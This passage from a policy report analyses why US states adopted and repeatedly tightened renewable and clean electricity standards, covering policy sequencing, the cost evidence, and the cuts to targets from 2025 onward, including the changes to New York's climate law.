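| New Mexico | 2019 | 100% zero-carbon | 2045 | Democratic | Obligation on investor-owned utilities |
| Washington | 2019 | 100% zero-carbon | 2045 | Democratic | State policy, with a duty on utilities |
| New York | 2019 | 100% zero-emission | 2040 | Democratic | Regulator must create a program |
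| Minnesota | 2023 | 100% carbon-free | 2040 | Democratic | Utility obligation; regulator can delay it |
| Michigan | 2023 | 100% clean | 2040 | Democratic | Utility obligation |
| Vermont | 2024 | 100% renewable | 2030 | Democratic legislature, Republican governor | Utility obligation |

DSIRE's map gives 2050 as Michigan's deadline, but the 2023 act sets 2040. Vermont's legislature passed its law over the governor's veto.

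Most states that adopted 100 percent targets followed California in counting more than renewables toward them. On DSIRE's map, only Hawaii, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and the District of Columbia have a 100 percent renewable standard. The other 19 states have a clean energy standard or goal, often in addition to a lower renewable target. New Mexico, for example, requires investor-owned utilities to reach 80 percent renewable power by 2040 and 100 percent clean power by 2045.

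Elections explain much of the timing of these laws, even though they appear to have spread outward from California. Democrats won full control of New Mexico and New York in November 2018, and of Minnesota and Michigan in November 2022. Each state passed its law by the end of the following year. If Minnesota and Michigan had been reacting mainly to California, it would be odd for them to wait five years and then act in the first year that Democrats could pass a bill without Republican votes. The new majorities may still have taken the idea of a 100 percent target from other states.

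The deadlines also show little sign of one-upmanship at first. Hawaii chose 2045 as a compromise between its two chambers, and California, New Mexico and Washington then chose the same year. They may have copied Hawaii, but legislatures nearly always pick deadlines ending in 0 or 5, so four states could easily have picked the same one by chance. New York's deadline was 2040 and Vermont's was earlier still, which is what we would expect if states were trying to beat one another. However, a deadline is a poor measure of effort unless we also know how much clean power a state already has.

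The evidence that states shared legislation is better. NCEL's *Landmark Legislation*, a page from a network of environmental legislators, calls Hawaii's law a useful model for others. The network helped put the law's text, letters of support and vote counts in an online handbook for legislators elsewhere. As with the earlier standards, though, a state could copy the law without trying to outdo it.

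### What sponsors said about other states

The clearest appeal to rivalry came from the Blue Planet Foundation, a clean energy group that campaigned for Hawaii's bill. In testimony filed alongside Ono's, it listed places with more ambitious plans and concluded that Hawaii "should not fall behind". Vermont, whose governor had proposed 90 percent, was the only American state on the list. The others were Aruba, Germany, Denmark and Scotland. A newspaper op-ed by three of the foundation's board members named Iceland, Tokelau, San Francisco and San Jose. These examples may have reassured legislators that 100 percent was possible, but Hawaii hardly competes with a country like Denmark. The foundation also had good reason to choose examples that helped its case.

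After the bill passed, Governor David Ige thanked legislators for keeping Hawaii "a national leader in clean energy". Mark Glick, the head of the state energy office, told Mykleseth that people were saying, "Instead of looking to California, look to Hawaii." These remarks suggest that Hawaii's officials cared about their reputation and saw California as the state to beat. They are weaker evidence that rivalry caused the law, because they came after the vote and the state's fuel costs were reason enough to act.

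Coverage of California's SB 100 mentions Hawaii mostly to say that it set a 100 percent target first, and no sponsor seems to have argued that California had to catch up. De León called his plan the most ambitious program in the world, and after the signing he said California had "sent a message to the rest of the world", according to ThinkProgress' *California governor signs historic renewables legislation on eve of climate summit*. Adam Gray, who opposed the bill, accused its supporters of trying to impress progressives around the country, and his complaint fits de León's Senate campaign fairly well.

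Supporters also wanted other states to copy California's law. Wisland hoped it would set a precedent for others, and the solar industry's trade group, SEIA, called it "a new benchmark for other states" in *Governor Brown’s Signing of California’s ‘Monumental’ Clean Energy Bill Major Step Forward*. A state that wants others to follow is not quite racing them, but if it enjoys being in front, it might raise its target again when they catch up.

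Californians did name one rival, the federal government. Former governor Arnold Schwarzenegger and former vice president Al Gore each wrote to legislators in the week before the Assembly vote, citing President Trump's climate policies as a reason to pass the bill. Brown said at the signing that the law showed California's support for the Paris climate agreement, which Trump had decided to leave. Every Democratic legislature faced the same president, so his policies may help explain the laws of 2018 and 2019, but they cannot explain the laws that Minnesota and Michigan passed while Joe Biden was president.

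## What made repeated tightening politically possible

California's legislature tightened the renewable requirement in 2006, 2011 and 2015, under Presidents Bush and Obama. Opposition to President Trump may have helped pass the 2018 law, but it does not explain the earlier ones. Perhaps each law made the next one easier to pass. Researchers call this policy sequencing, which means ordering measures so that each one weakens the obstacles to a stricter one.

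### The theory of policy sequencing

Economists have long recommended a price on carbon emissions, but few governments have set a high one. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) argues that governments often can't directly remove the barriers they face, but can start with a weaker or less efficient policy whose effects lower a barrier, and then tighten that policy. Its clearest example of rising stringency, in both California and Germany, is the renewable target.

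In the model, the most restrictive barrier sets the limit. Suppose voters would accept the cost of a 40 percent target, but utilities can block anything above 30 percent. Cheaper solar panels would not raise the target, because the utilities could still block any increase. If the legislature won the utilities over with an exemption, the target could rise to 40 percent, where cost would become the limit.

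Pahle and colleagues group the barriers under four headings:

- **Cost.** A stricter target forces suppliers to use more expensive options. A government can support a new technology until it gets cheap, and can let companies trade so that they comply in the cheapest way. In California, the authors point to the falling price of wind and solar power.
- **Winners and losers.** The companies that lose from a climate law are often few and well organized, while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. A government can create new beneficiaries, or soften the losers' opposition with exemptions and compensation. The authors think that decades of Californian energy policy got utilities used to regulation and built up a renewable industry, which helped defeat a 2010 ballot initiative against the state's climate law.
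- **Institutions.** Agencies may lack expertise, politicians may care mostly about the short term, and a reform may need the consent of too many people. A government can build on agencies that already do similar work, and it can turn their rules into statutes, which are harder to undo. California's 2002 standard followed earlier work by state agencies, although the legislature had rejected the first version in 1996.
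- **Free riding.** A state pays for emissions cuts that benefit everyone, and its factories may leave for places with laxer rules. It can link its policies with those of other governments, as California did when it joined its carbon market to Quebec's, or its demand can spread clean technology to its neighbors.

Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, focus on the first two. They argue that early support for clean energy in California and the European Union built up interest groups that favored cutting emissions and made the necessary technology cheaper. They also warn that companies may collect more support than they need, and that a government may get stuck with an inefficient policy. More recently, the Roosevelt Institute (2025) has similarly recommended that the United States invest in clean industries before it taxes carbon.

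A renewable portfolio standard (RPS) fits the theory a little awkwardly. It gives developers a market, like a subsidy, but it also imposes a mandate on utilities, so it creates supporters but can also create opponents.

Pahle and colleagues say that testing their theory requires showing that a barrier existed, that an earlier policy helped lower it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do, and they offer their account of California as a source of hypotheses. Several of the causes below come from their list, while others, such as distant deadlines and one-party control, are minor or absent there.

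### Falling wind and solar prices

When renewable power gets cheaper, a legislature can raise the target without raising the cost of compliance. Californian suppliers' new renewable contracts averaged about 12.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2011 and 3.81 cents in 2018, so the same money bought more than three times as much electricity.

| Year of law | Renewable requirement | Average price of new contracts, cents per kWh |
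|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 20% by 2017 | 5.4 or 9.4 (in 2003) |
| 2006 | 20% by 2010 | shortly before the 2007 peak |
| 2011 | 33% by 2020 | 12.6 or 13.3 |
| 2015 | 50% by 2030 | 6.9 |
| 2018 | 60% by 2030 | 3.81 |

These prices come from several reports by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which do not form a consistent series. Power Magazine took the figures of 5.4 cents for 2003 and 13.3 cents for 2011 from one of them. Evwind's *The cost of solar power* gives 12.6 cents for contracts approved in 2011. CPUC's *Costs and Savings for the California Renewables Portfolio Standard in 2016* (2017) gives 9.4 cents for 2003 and 6.9 cents for 2015. *Costs and Cost Savings for the RPS Program* (Albright, Singh and colleagues, 2020) adjusts for inflation and puts the peak in 2007. It dates contracts by signing date rather than CPUC approval date, which probably explains the earlier peak.

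In every series, though, prices fell steeply before the laws of 2015 and 2018. Solar contract prices fell 77 percent between 2008 and 2016, and wind contract prices fell 47 percent between 2007 and 2015, according to NewEnergyNews' *California's Renewables Portfolio Standard Annual Report* (2017). Falling prices are a plausible cause of those two laws, but they can't explain the 2006 law. They explain the 2011 law only if legislators were counting on a decline that had barely reached new contracts.

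The period since 2018 is only a weak test of the idea that cheap power helps to raise targets. Contract prices kept falling, to 2.82 cents in 2019, according to Albright and colleagues. They have since risen, and CPUC's *Cost and Cost Savings of the RPS Program* (2026) gives 8.1 cents for 2024 and 6.1 cents for 2025, both in 2025 dollars. California has not changed the 60 percent requirement since 2018. The lack of an increase after prices rose fits the idea, but California also left the requirement alone while prices were at their lowest.

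It also matters why the price of solar power fell. If California's own law caused the fall, it was part of an internal ratchet, but if the cause lay elsewhere, California was responding to the same outside event as every other state. Pahle and colleagues credit both global markets and programs like California's, without saying how much each contributed. They report that the national median price of building a large solar plant fell by almost 60 percent between 2007–2009 and 2015, to $2.70 per watt, and that California's median in 2015 was about the same. If Californian builders had gained a lot from local experience, we would expect their plants to be cheaper than the national median.

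Germany probably did more than California to bring down the price of solar power in the early years. It created a protected market for solar when the technology needed support of around €500 per MWh. *Building Climate Policy in the States* (Trachtman 2019) cites research that found such policies were a key reason solar panels got cheaper. So the policies of many governments may well have caused much of the price fall, and California would have benefited from it even if its own target had been lower.

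### Developers, unions and landowners

A renewable target gives developers customers, and some developers will lobby for a higher target. In California, most renewable power companies opposed the first standard in 2002, but the industry backed the increases of 2011 and 2018.

The change of sides is well documented, but it is less clear that the standard caused it. Vestas, one of the supporters in 2011, is a Danish company that was selling turbines long before 2002, so California's law gave an existing company a market. The independent generators opposed the 33 percent bills of 2009, so developers evidently cared about the details of each bill as well as the size of the target.

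Building trades unions gain work from building solar farms, but labor support has been mixed. One local of the electrical workers' union supported Hawaii's 100 percent law, while another helped stop California's bill in 2017. The California local's members already had jobs on the existing grid and could lose from a change that created jobs for others.

Landowners can earn rent from wind turbines, and many of them live in rural districts that elect Republicans. This could make them useful allies for a standard, but there is little direct evidence that they affected votes on one. Scott Schwab, the Kansas Republican who helped block the 2013 rollback, talked about jobs. Trachtman suggests that a feed-in tariff, which guarantees generators a fixed price, may win more rural support than an RPS because it encourages independent producers.

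Some beneficiaries are also outside the state that sets the standard. California's standard seems to have encouraged wind farms in Wyoming, whose owners might lobby in Wyoming but have much less influence in Sacramento. Trachtman recommends that leading states loosen their in-state rules, which would lower costs and build support for clean energy elsewhere. That might help national climate policy, but it would weaken the local coalition that has to defend California's next target.

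New interest groups can also obstruct later steps. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable companies opposed a stricter carbon price that would have replaced their subsidies. An industry created by a policy will defend it, perhaps even when the government has found a better one. Trachtman says the evidence for many of these feedback effects is still only qualitative and anecdotal.

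### Who pays, and when customers notice

A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of renewable contracts from its customers, so it may lose little from a higher target as long as the power arrives and regulators approve the contracts. This helps explain why Duke Energy defended North Carolina's standard while FirstEnergy fought Ohio's, but this is only one comparison, and the companies differed in other ways.

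California's large utilities could also recover these costs, but that did not make them reliable supporters. All three opposed the earlier deadline in 2006 and SB 100 in July 2018. Cost recovery may have weakened their opposition, but they still had reasons to object, since shareholders pay the penalties for missing a target and customers angry about their bills complain to the utility.

Customers may not connect a higher bill with the standard. A carbon tax has a visible price, whereas the cost of an RPS is mixed in with everything else the utility buys. Pahle and colleagues suggest that hidden costs may be a political advantage of regulatory standards, even though economists value transparency. In Germany, customers paid for renewables through a surcharge, which rose from €35.90 per MWh in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013. The public criticism that followed pushed the government to reform its subsidies.

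In California, the cost was even less visible because utilities signed contracts long before they paid for the power. When the legislature adopted the 33 percent target in 2011, new contracts cost over 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, but judging by Evwind's figures, utilities were paying an average of only about 8 cents for the renewable power they received. Many of the expensive contracts were for plants that developers had not finished, so legislators could vote for the target before customers had paid much for the contracts already signed to meet it.

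By 2018 the lag had the opposite effect. New renewable contracts cost 3.81 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the large utilities paid an average of 10.6 cents for renewable power because they were still buying from older plants. Their other power cost 9 cents, according to the CPUC. Supporters of SB 100 could reasonably argue that the next plants would be much cheaper than the ones customers were paying for.

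### What voters will accept

Stokes and Warshaw (2017), in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support*, tested how much cost matters to voters. In August 2016 they asked 2,500 Americans about a hypothetical bill requiring 35 percent renewable electricity in their state by 2025. Each person saw randomly selected facts about the bill's effect on electricity bills, jobs and air pollution, its connection to climate change, and which party's legislators supported it. For each topic, a control group saw no information on that topic. Because the selection was random, differences in support between the groups show the effect of the information.

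| Information about the bill | Change in share supporting it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adds $2 a month to household bills | −6 |
| Adds $10 a month to household bills | −13 |
| Creates several thousand jobs in the state | +7 |
| Creates few jobs | −3.2 |
| Reduces harmful air pollution | +6.7 |
| Most Republican state legislators support it | +5.5 |

Information about climate change made no detectable difference to support, whether it came from supporters, opponents or both. These figures suggest that a promise of jobs roughly offsets the support lost to a cost increase of $2 a month, but only about half the loss from a $10 increase. Stokes and Warshaw estimate that the $10 increase could turn majority support into majority opposition in 33 states. This estimate assumes that the effect is the same in every state, but they checked that only across four large regions. They also consider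 such a large increase very unlikely in the short term. The sample resembled the population but was not randomly drawn from it, and a sentence in a survey influences people much less than months of advertising.

Based on a 2014 survey of 56,200 people, support for an RPS exceeded 60 percent in 13 states, all of which had a binding one. Legislators may be following the public, but living with a standard may also make people like it. But Kansas made its standard voluntary in 2015, even though support there was higher than in Minnesota or Colorado.

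Polls by the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) show the same sensitivity to cost. *Californians and the Environment* (2014) reports that in July 2014, 76 percent of adults favored the state's 33 percent law, but only 46 percent did if it meant paying more for electricity. That 30-point drop is far larger than any in the experiment, presumably because the question drew attention only to the cost. The Heising-Simons Foundation's *PPIC Statewide Survey* (2016) reports that two years later, most Californians said they would pay more for renewable electricity to help reduce global warming. Mentioning that purpose in the question may have helped.

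The 100 percent target was popular before and after it became law. While the legislature was considering it, PPIC's *State's Climate Change Actions Get Majority Support* found 76 percent of adults in favor, with majorities in both parties. In July 2018, 72 percent were in favor and 21 percent opposed (PPIC's *Californians' Views on Climate Change* (2018), margin of error 3.4 points). A year later, 71 percent approved of the new law, compared with 53 percent for the state's carbon market (PPIC's *Californians and the Environment* (2019)). We would expect that gap if people dislike visible prices, though the carbon market may also just be harder to explain.

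PPIC's survey questions on SB 100 described it as requiring all of the state's electricity to come from renewable sources, but the law also counts nuclear power and large dams. Respondents were therefore approving of something stricter than the legislature passed, and the questions did not mention a cost. Public support probably made the votes safer for legislators, but it barely changed between 2014 and 2019, so it can't explain why the legislature acted in some years and not in others.

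### Spare compliance

An electricity supplier has less to fear from a higher target if it has already contracted for more renewable power than the current one requires. By 2017, California's large utilities had signed enough contracts to exceed the 33 percent target for 2020, and they expected to meet the 2030 requirement of 50 percent ten years early. In 2018, the legislature raised the 2030 requirement to 60 percent.

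The large utilities were probably not as far ahead as this forecast implied. Albright and colleagues put the utilities' renewable share at 37 percent in 2019, so 50 percent by 2020 looks optimistic. Some of the surplus may also have come from losing customers to community choice aggregators. For example, a utility that sells 10 million MWh a year and buys 3.5 million MWh of renewable power has a 35 percent share. If customers who use 3 million MWh leave and the utility keeps its contracts, its share rises to 50 percent with no new renewable generation.

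The suppliers that gained those customers still needed to buy more renewable power. The CPUC forecast that, without further purchases, renewables would make up 30 percent of community choice aggregators' supply in 2020 and only 11 percent of competitive suppliers'. The three large utilities had made most of the surplus renewable purchases, and they still opposed the 2018 bill.

California's earlier increases did not depend on utilities being ahead of schedule either. The utilities were behind in 2006, and in 2011 they were ahead only if one counted contracts for many plants that might never be built. In Hawaii, the utility already planned to exceed the 2030 requirement and supported the 100 percent law. But Texas met its final target years early and did not set a higher one, so a surplus does not lead to stricter rules unless someone in power wants them.

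### Safety valves and distant deadlines

Cost caps, waivers and exemptions reassure companies that a target will not become ruinous. California's 2011 law included a cost limit and waivers for delayed projects, and Duke made its support for North Carolina's standard conditional on a cost cap. Germany went furthest. By 2016 it had exempted more than 2,100 companies from at least part of the renewable surcharge, and those companies used around a quarter of the country's electricity. Pahle and colleagues report a widespread view that the exemptions kept heavy industry from blocking the policy.

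Such concessions can be hard to withdraw, although European governments did eventually stop giving most power plants free carbon permits. They also don't guarantee that a standard will survive. Ohio's legislature froze the state's standard despite its cost cap. A cap addresses complaints about cost, but it doesn't help a company like FirstEnergy that loses money when its competitors grow.

A distant deadline lets legislators take credit for a target their successors will have to meet. Hawaii's law leaves most of the increase until after 2030, and California's zero-carbon goal was 27 years away when the governor signed it into law. Pahle and colleagues treat politicians' short-term outlook as a barrier to climate policy, but it may have helped here because the costs, like the benefits, were far off.

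Distant deadlines plausibly made tightening easier, but this explanation is largely untested. Stokes and Warshaw gave every respondent the same deadline, so their experiment can't show whether a later one would have been more popular. California's 2006 law is evidence against the explanation, since it moved the deadline seven years closer.

### One-party control

Democrats controlled both chambers of California's legislature when it passed each of the five laws. Only the 2006 law passed under a Republican governor, and he had already endorsed its new deadline. Lasting control by one party protects a standard from repeal between increases. It may also persuade opponents to bargain over the details, because they expect to face the same majority next year.

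Trachtman observes that climate action has mostly been limited to states controlled by Democrats, while Republican states have stood still or retreated. Public opinion doesn't explain the difference. In a 2018 survey he cites, just over 54 percent of people in states with Democratic governors wanted their governor to do more about climate change, compared with just over 53 percent in states with Republican governors.

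Trachtman notes that leading Democrats and Republicans jointly called for climate action as late as 2008. A state could adopt a low target in the 1990s with votes from both parties, but raising it later usually required a Democratic majority.

Party control of the legislature still doesn't explain the timing in California. Four bills to enact the 33 percent target failed between 2007 and 2010, even though Democrats held the majority. In 2018 nine Assembly Democrats voted against SB 100, which passed with three votes to spare. A majority makes an increase possible, and the other causes help determine whether enough of its members vote for one.

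### California's causal chain, link by link

If sequencing explains California's increases, we should be able to follow the effects of one target through to the next.

*The target led to contracts.* California's 2002 law required suppliers to buy renewable power, and the CPUC had approved nearly 200 contracts by the end of 2011. Suppliers would have signed some of these anyway, but they are unlikely to have signed all of them at the prices of the time.

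*Contracts led to power plants.* This is also documented, though it happened slowly. Little of the new capacity was running by the end of 2011, but five years later the large utilities got more than a third of their electricity from renewables.

The fall in prices is documented, but the claim that California's plants contributed to it is an inference. Contract prices rose over the first nine years of the standard, and much of the later fall had causes outside the state.

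*Growth and lower prices led to support from industry and labor.* Lists of each bill's supporters document the industry's support. It is reasonable to infer that this support resulted from the earlier target, because developers had a growing business in California to protect. The link is weak for labor, given the electrical workers' opposition in 2017.

The most important link in the causal chain, that support led to the next target, is almost entirely inferred. The best evidence is that Republican Senator Sharon Runner changed sides in 2011 over jobs in her district. But the 2011 bill would have passed both chambers without any Republican votes. Jobs may also have swayed some Democrats, and industry support may have deterred a stronger campaign against the bill, but neither effect would be visible in a vote count.

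The 2006 and 2011 increases came before most of the chain could have taken effect, when few new plants were running and prices were high. The chain fits the 2015 and 2018 increases much better, because by then the state had a large industry, cheap contracts and utilities with a surplus. Yet the 2018 bill passed the Assembly only narrowly. Perhaps the earlier laws had lowered the barriers but the legislature was now asking for more, including a path to 100 percent, or perhaps the earlier laws mattered less than the theory implies.

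### The same causes in states that stalled

Pahle and colleagues developed their theory by looking at California and Germany, which a summary on Legal Planet's page for *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2018) describes as leaders in climate policy. This creates a selection problem. Anyone who studies only places that raised their targets will find falling prices and growing industries, but can't tell whether places that stopped had them too.

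Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (*Starting low, reaching high?*, 2020) used documents and interviews with 19 experts to trace how the European Union tightened its carbon market and its renewable energy law. They concluded that feedback from earlier policies had helped. But they describe both policies as "most likely" cases, where they already had reason to expect a ratchet, and acknowledge that their comparison can't fully isolate causes.

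Two American states that weakened their standards make a useful comparison.

| | California, 2018 | Ohio, 2014 | Kansas, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar prices | Falling | Falling | Falling |
| Local renewable industry | Large | Solar factories | Wind farms |
| Suppliers ahead of the target | Large utilities were | Met or exceeded it in 2011 | Probably |
| Majority support in surveys | Yes | Yes | Yes |
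| Control of the legislature | Democratic | Republican | Republican |
| Outcome | Raised to 60% | Frozen for two years | Made voluntary |

Most of the supposed causes of tightening were present in all three states, and party control is the clearest difference between them. Three states are too few to prove that it was decisive, and the table doesn't show differences of degree. For example, California's industry depended on the mandate more than Kansas's did. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that cheap renewables, a local industry and a popular policy are enough to produce repeated tightening.

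North Carolina fits this reading fairly well. Its renewable requirement survived the 2013 rollback attempt but has not risen since, although the state later adopted a separate target for cutting the power sector's emissions.

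## Costs, results and the cuts to targets since 2025

In surveys, support for a renewable target drops when people learn that it will raise their electricity bills. Whether legislators leave a standard unchanged should therefore depend a good deal on its cost and what customers get for the money. Bills have since risen in many states, and from 2025 several of those states cut, froze or loosened targets that had looked secure.

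### What the standards cost customers

Barbose estimates that complying with renewable portfolio standards (RPS) costs about 5 percent of customers' electricity bills on average, or $7.50 on a monthly bill of $150. The estimate uses each state's latest available data, usually from 2024 or 2025. The August 2025 edition of Barbose's report put the average at 4 percent. The cost is below 1 percent of bills in seven states and above 10 percent in four. The highest costs come from solar carve-outs, and New Jersey and Massachusetts are phasing out their expensive older ones.

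He has to use two methods. Where customers can choose their supplier, he adds up what suppliers spend on certificates and compliance payments. Where a monopoly utility serves everyone, he relies on estimates from utilities and regulators, who compare the price of renewable contracts with what the utility would otherwise have paid for power. That comparison is partly guesswork. If a utility buys wind power at $50 per MWh, the standard costs $5 per MWh if the utility would otherwise have paid $45, but saves $10 if gas is expensive and the alternative is $60.

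Barbose describes the figures as a partial accounting of costs and benefits. The price of a certificate doesn't include the new transmission lines that a distant wind farm needs, for example, or the value of cleaner air. A percentage of the bill can also mislead when bills rise for other reasons. A cost of $6 is 5 percent of a $120 bill, but 4 percent if expensive gas pushes the bill to $150.

Costs can rise much faster than the requirement, as they did in Rhode Island. Suppliers there spent about $8 million in 2018 to meet a requirement of 13 percent and nearly $60 million in 2023 to meet one of 23 percent, according to Providence Business News. Each percentage point cost about four times as much in 2023, presumably because certificates had become more expensive. A legislator who voted for the higher percentages could easily have underestimated what they would cost.

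### How much renewable power they added

Developers added 43 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the United States in 2025. By Barbose's count, 34 percent of it was linked to an RPS or a clean electricity standard (CES), compared with 60 to 70 percent in earlier years. The share fell because purchases by other buyers grew faster, especially those by companies that sign their own contracts for renewable power. Capacity linked to the standards was about 15 gigawatts in 2025, close to the record of about 16 set in 2024.

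Barbose treats his percentages, including the 34 percent, as upper bounds on how much new capacity suppliers use for compliance. He counts a plant if its buyer has to comply with a standard, but he also counts many plants that a state has only certified as eligible. For example, he would count a certified wind farm even if a technology company contracted for all its power and never sold a certificate to a supplier that needs one. The 34 percent therefore does not measure the share of new plants that the standards caused.

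Even perfect records of who used which certificate wouldn't show whether a standard caused a plant to be built. A utility may meet its target with cheap solar power it would have bought anyway, in which case the standard added nothing. But an early standard may have helped train the crews and attract the lenders that later built and financed plants for other customers. Those plants wouldn't count, even though the standard would have contributed to them.

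Barbose also compares the growth in renewable generation with the increase the standards required, and this comparison has the same weakness. Renewable generation other than hydropower grew by 836 million MWh between 2000 and 2025, and the standards required an increase of 332 million MWh, equal to 40 percent of that growth.

The regional figures are more informative. In Texas and the Midwest, renewable generation grew far more than the standards required, so the standards can't have been the main reason for most of the recent growth. In the Northeast and the Mid-Atlantic, requirements grew faster than local renewable generation, and suppliers had to import some of the difference. Nearly all of the Northeast's recent additions serve its standards, so it is much less likely that developers there would have built the same plants without them.

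### Greenstone and Nath's higher estimate

The economists Michael Greenstone and Ishan Nath tried to measure the full effect on prices in a 2019 working paper, *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?* They compared electricity price changes in states that adopted a standard with changes over the same years in states that had not, rather than adding up certificate costs. If prices rose by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first group and by 1.7 cents in the second, the estimated effect of the standard would be the difference, 1.3 cents.

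Greenstone and Nath found that retail prices were 11 percent higher seven years after a state adopted a standard and 17 percent higher after twelve. The second figure is more than three times Barbose's average. They also estimated that each ton of carbon dioxide avoided cost at least $130, although their estimate of the fall in emissions was imprecise. A later revision gave a lower range, still generally above $100 a ton.

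Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Greenstone and Nath's method captures the costs of new transmission lines, backup for when the wind drops, and payments to the owners of plants that close early. Customers pay for all of these, but certificate prices include none of them.

The size of the effect is still hard to explain. After twelve years, the standards required only 4.2 percentage points more renewable power than the states already had, while prices were 2 cents per kilowatt-hour higher, which is $20 for every MWh sold:

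implied cost per additional renewable MWh = $20 ÷ 0.042 ≈ $476

Massachusetts suppliers never had to pay more than about $70 for a missing certificate in the state's main class. Grid costs would have to account for most of the other $400, which seems too much for such a small increase in wind and solar power.

Something other than the standards may have raised prices in these states. Many of them also charged customers for efficiency programs, joined a carbon market or restructured their electricity industry. Greenstone and Nath's comparison removes permanent differences between states and changes that affected all states equally. It cannot fully separate the effect of a standard from that of another policy the state adopted at around the same time. Their data also end in 2015, before most of the fall in the cost of solar power had reached customers' bills. The estimate is a good reason to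 think that certificate costs understate the total, but it does not reliably show what a 60 percent target costs now.

This kind of comparison can give wrong results when states adopt a policy in different years and its effects build up slowly. Deschenes, Malloy and McDonald (2023), in *Causal effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on renewable investments and generation*, used newer methods designed for that situation and data through 2019. They found that a standard raised a state's wind capacity by 600 to 1,200 megawatts, or about 44 percent, and had no clear effect on solar capacity. Most of the new wind farms arrived at least five years after the law took effect.

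The standards appear to have caused substantial construction, at least of wind farms. But the results are delayed, so a governor who inherits a standard in its third year may face complaints about its cost before it has achieved much.

### Sixteen changes, or fifteen

Legislators introduced 187 bills on renewable and clean electricity standards between January 2025 and March 2026. Barbose reports in one place that 16 became law and in another that legislatures enacted 15. The difference is probably Arizona, where utility regulators had created the standard by rule and could repeal it without the legislature. New York could also explain it, because Barbose lists a change there that became law only in May, after the count ended.

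Either way, very few of the bills passed. Of the 137 that proposed major changes, such as a new target, 6 passed by the higher count, compared with 10 of the 50 that proposed minor ones. This is a reason for caution about ratchets in general, because most bills fail whatever they propose, so a target can survive for years without much effort to defend it.

Arizona's repeal was the most drastic change, but it may have had little practical effect because the standard had already reached its final level of 15 percent in 2025. Montana's standard had also stopped rising before its repeal.

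Connecticut lowered its requirement for the main class of renewables through 2030. It also stopped counting landfill gas and some biomass, which partly offsets the cut. If a state lowers its target from 30 to 25 percent but disqualifies sources that had been supplying 5 percent of sales, suppliers need as much wind and solar power as before. The lower percentage therefore overstates Connecticut's cut, by an amount that depends on how much of the disqualified landfill gas and biomass its suppliers had been using.

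North Carolina removed the 2030 target for cutting emissions from Duke Energy's power plants but kept the one for 2050. Legislators did not change the state's renewable standard, which Duke had defended in 2013. An emissions target limits how much the utility can run its existing coal and gas plants, which constrains its business more than having to buy some renewable power.

New Jersey held its 2026 requirement at the 2025 level. Barbose classes this as a minor revision.

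Two states added requirements instead. Maine extended its targets for newer renewable plants through 2040 and created a separate class that also accepts nuclear power. Virginia raised the share of the standard that Dominion Energy, its largest utility, must meet with small local generators from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the standard required Dominion to obtain 4 million certificates in a year, the number from small generators would rise from 40,000 to 200,000, but the total would not change. According to Barbose's description, neither state raised the overall renewable percentage required in any year that already had a target.

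### What New York changed

New York was the largest state to retreat, though its statute shows a narrower change than Barbose describes. He writes that the state eliminated its economy-wide carbon targets, which he calls the basis for its RPS and CES, and he leaves open how this affects those standards.

New York's 2019 climate law required greenhouse gas emissions from the whole economy to be 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2030 and 85 percent below it by 2050. The Department of Environmental Conservation was supposed to write rules by the start of 2024 to ensure the state met these limits, but it never did. Environmental groups sued, and a judge told Governor Kathy Hochul's administration to issue the rules or get the law changed (Ajasa and Garber 2026, *State Budget Thrashes Landmark Climate Law*). Hochul, a Democrat, chose to change the law and put the amendments in the state budget.

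The amended law (New York State Legislature, 2026) gives the department until the end of 2028 to write the rules. The rules must still ensure that the state meets its 2050 limit, but no longer its 2030 limit. Instead, they must aim for a 60 percent cut by 2040 "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective". The legislature didn't amend the section that contains the 2030 limit, so the number is apparently still in the statute, but no agency has to write rules to achieve it. A memo from the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026), describes the state as having "effectively" abandoned the 2030 milestone, which is about right.

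The legislature also changed how New York counts emissions. The state used to compare each gas with carbon dioxide by the warming it causes over 20 years, and now uses 100 years. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down quickly, so a ton of it counts as roughly 80 tons of carbon dioxide over 20 years but fewer than 30 over 100. New York can therefore report much lower emissions from natural gas without burning any less of it. The state also stopped counting out-of-state emissions from extracting the fossil fuels it imports and piping them in.

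None of this changed the electricity targets, which are in a different law. The climate amendments, in Part VV of the budget bill, change only the Environmental Conservation Law. The section that sets the electricity targets, shown on the New York State Senate's page *Establishment of a renewable energy program* (2023), was last revised in 2023. It requires regulators to run a program to get 70 percent of the state's electricity from renewables in 2030 and to reach zero emissions by 2040. Caiazza, a critic of the program, reports in *New York's "Clean Energy" Plan Is Falling Further Behind, Facing Growing Risks* (2026) that officials measure the state against these targets in their draft progress review of July 2026, so they evidently still regard the targets as being in force.

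They may not last, though, and ending them wouldn't require a vote. The same section lets the Public Service Commission suspend or modify suppliers' obligations after a hearing if it finds, for example, that the program threatens reliable service or has caused many more customers to fall behind on their bills. A coalition petitioned for a hearing in January 2026, according to the Independent Power Producers of New York (2026), and the commission accepted comments on the request until May. Caiazza says that officials had already acknowledged in their previous review, in 2024, that the state was unlikely to reach 70 percent by 2030.

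Hochul argued that the original emissions targets would make energy prices soar and had become unrealistic because of the Trump administration's hostility to renewable power. Environmental groups disputed her cost estimates. Many legislators also opposed the changes and had rejected the new way of counting emissions three years earlier. But Assemblymember Anna Kelles said they could not get a budget without giving in.

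The lawsuit suggests that enforcing a binding target can lead a state to weaken it. The administration had been missing its deadline for two years with no change to the law, but after a judge required compliance, the state weakened the law. California's legislature also excused missed targets in 2011, but it raised the next target in the same bill.

### Rhode Island keeps 2033 and accepts more sources

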